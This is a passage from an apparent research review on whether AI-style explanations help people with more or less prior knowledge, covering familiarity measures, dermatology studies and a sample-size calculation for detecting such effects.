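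This was a weak test of prior knowledge because people reported full knowledge in only 2.5% of cases and none in 58%. It therefore mostly compares knowing nothing about a claim with knowing a little. People can also be familiar with a claim and still be wrong about it. Someone who has often heard a false rumour may call it familiar and reject a correct verdict because of it.

Across these experiments, neither professional status nor familiarity predicts a consistent benefit from explanations. In the dermatology studies of Xu and colleagues, written reasons tended to help laypeople and hurt physicians, the opposite of what we would expect if more knowledge always made explanations more useful. However, neither effect was significant, and the tasks differed.

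All of these experiments are too small to tell whether explanations help informed people more than uninformed ones. Suppose explanations raise accuracy by 0.18 standard deviations for people who know the task and not at all for people who don't. With equal numbers of both, the average benefit would be 0.09, the same as in Haag's meta-analysis. To detect the difference with 80% power, researchers would need about 970 people in each of four groups (informed and uninformed, with and without explanations), or nearly 3,900 people on a single task. Wang and Yin had the largest sample here, with 1,343 people spread over two tasks and ten groups.
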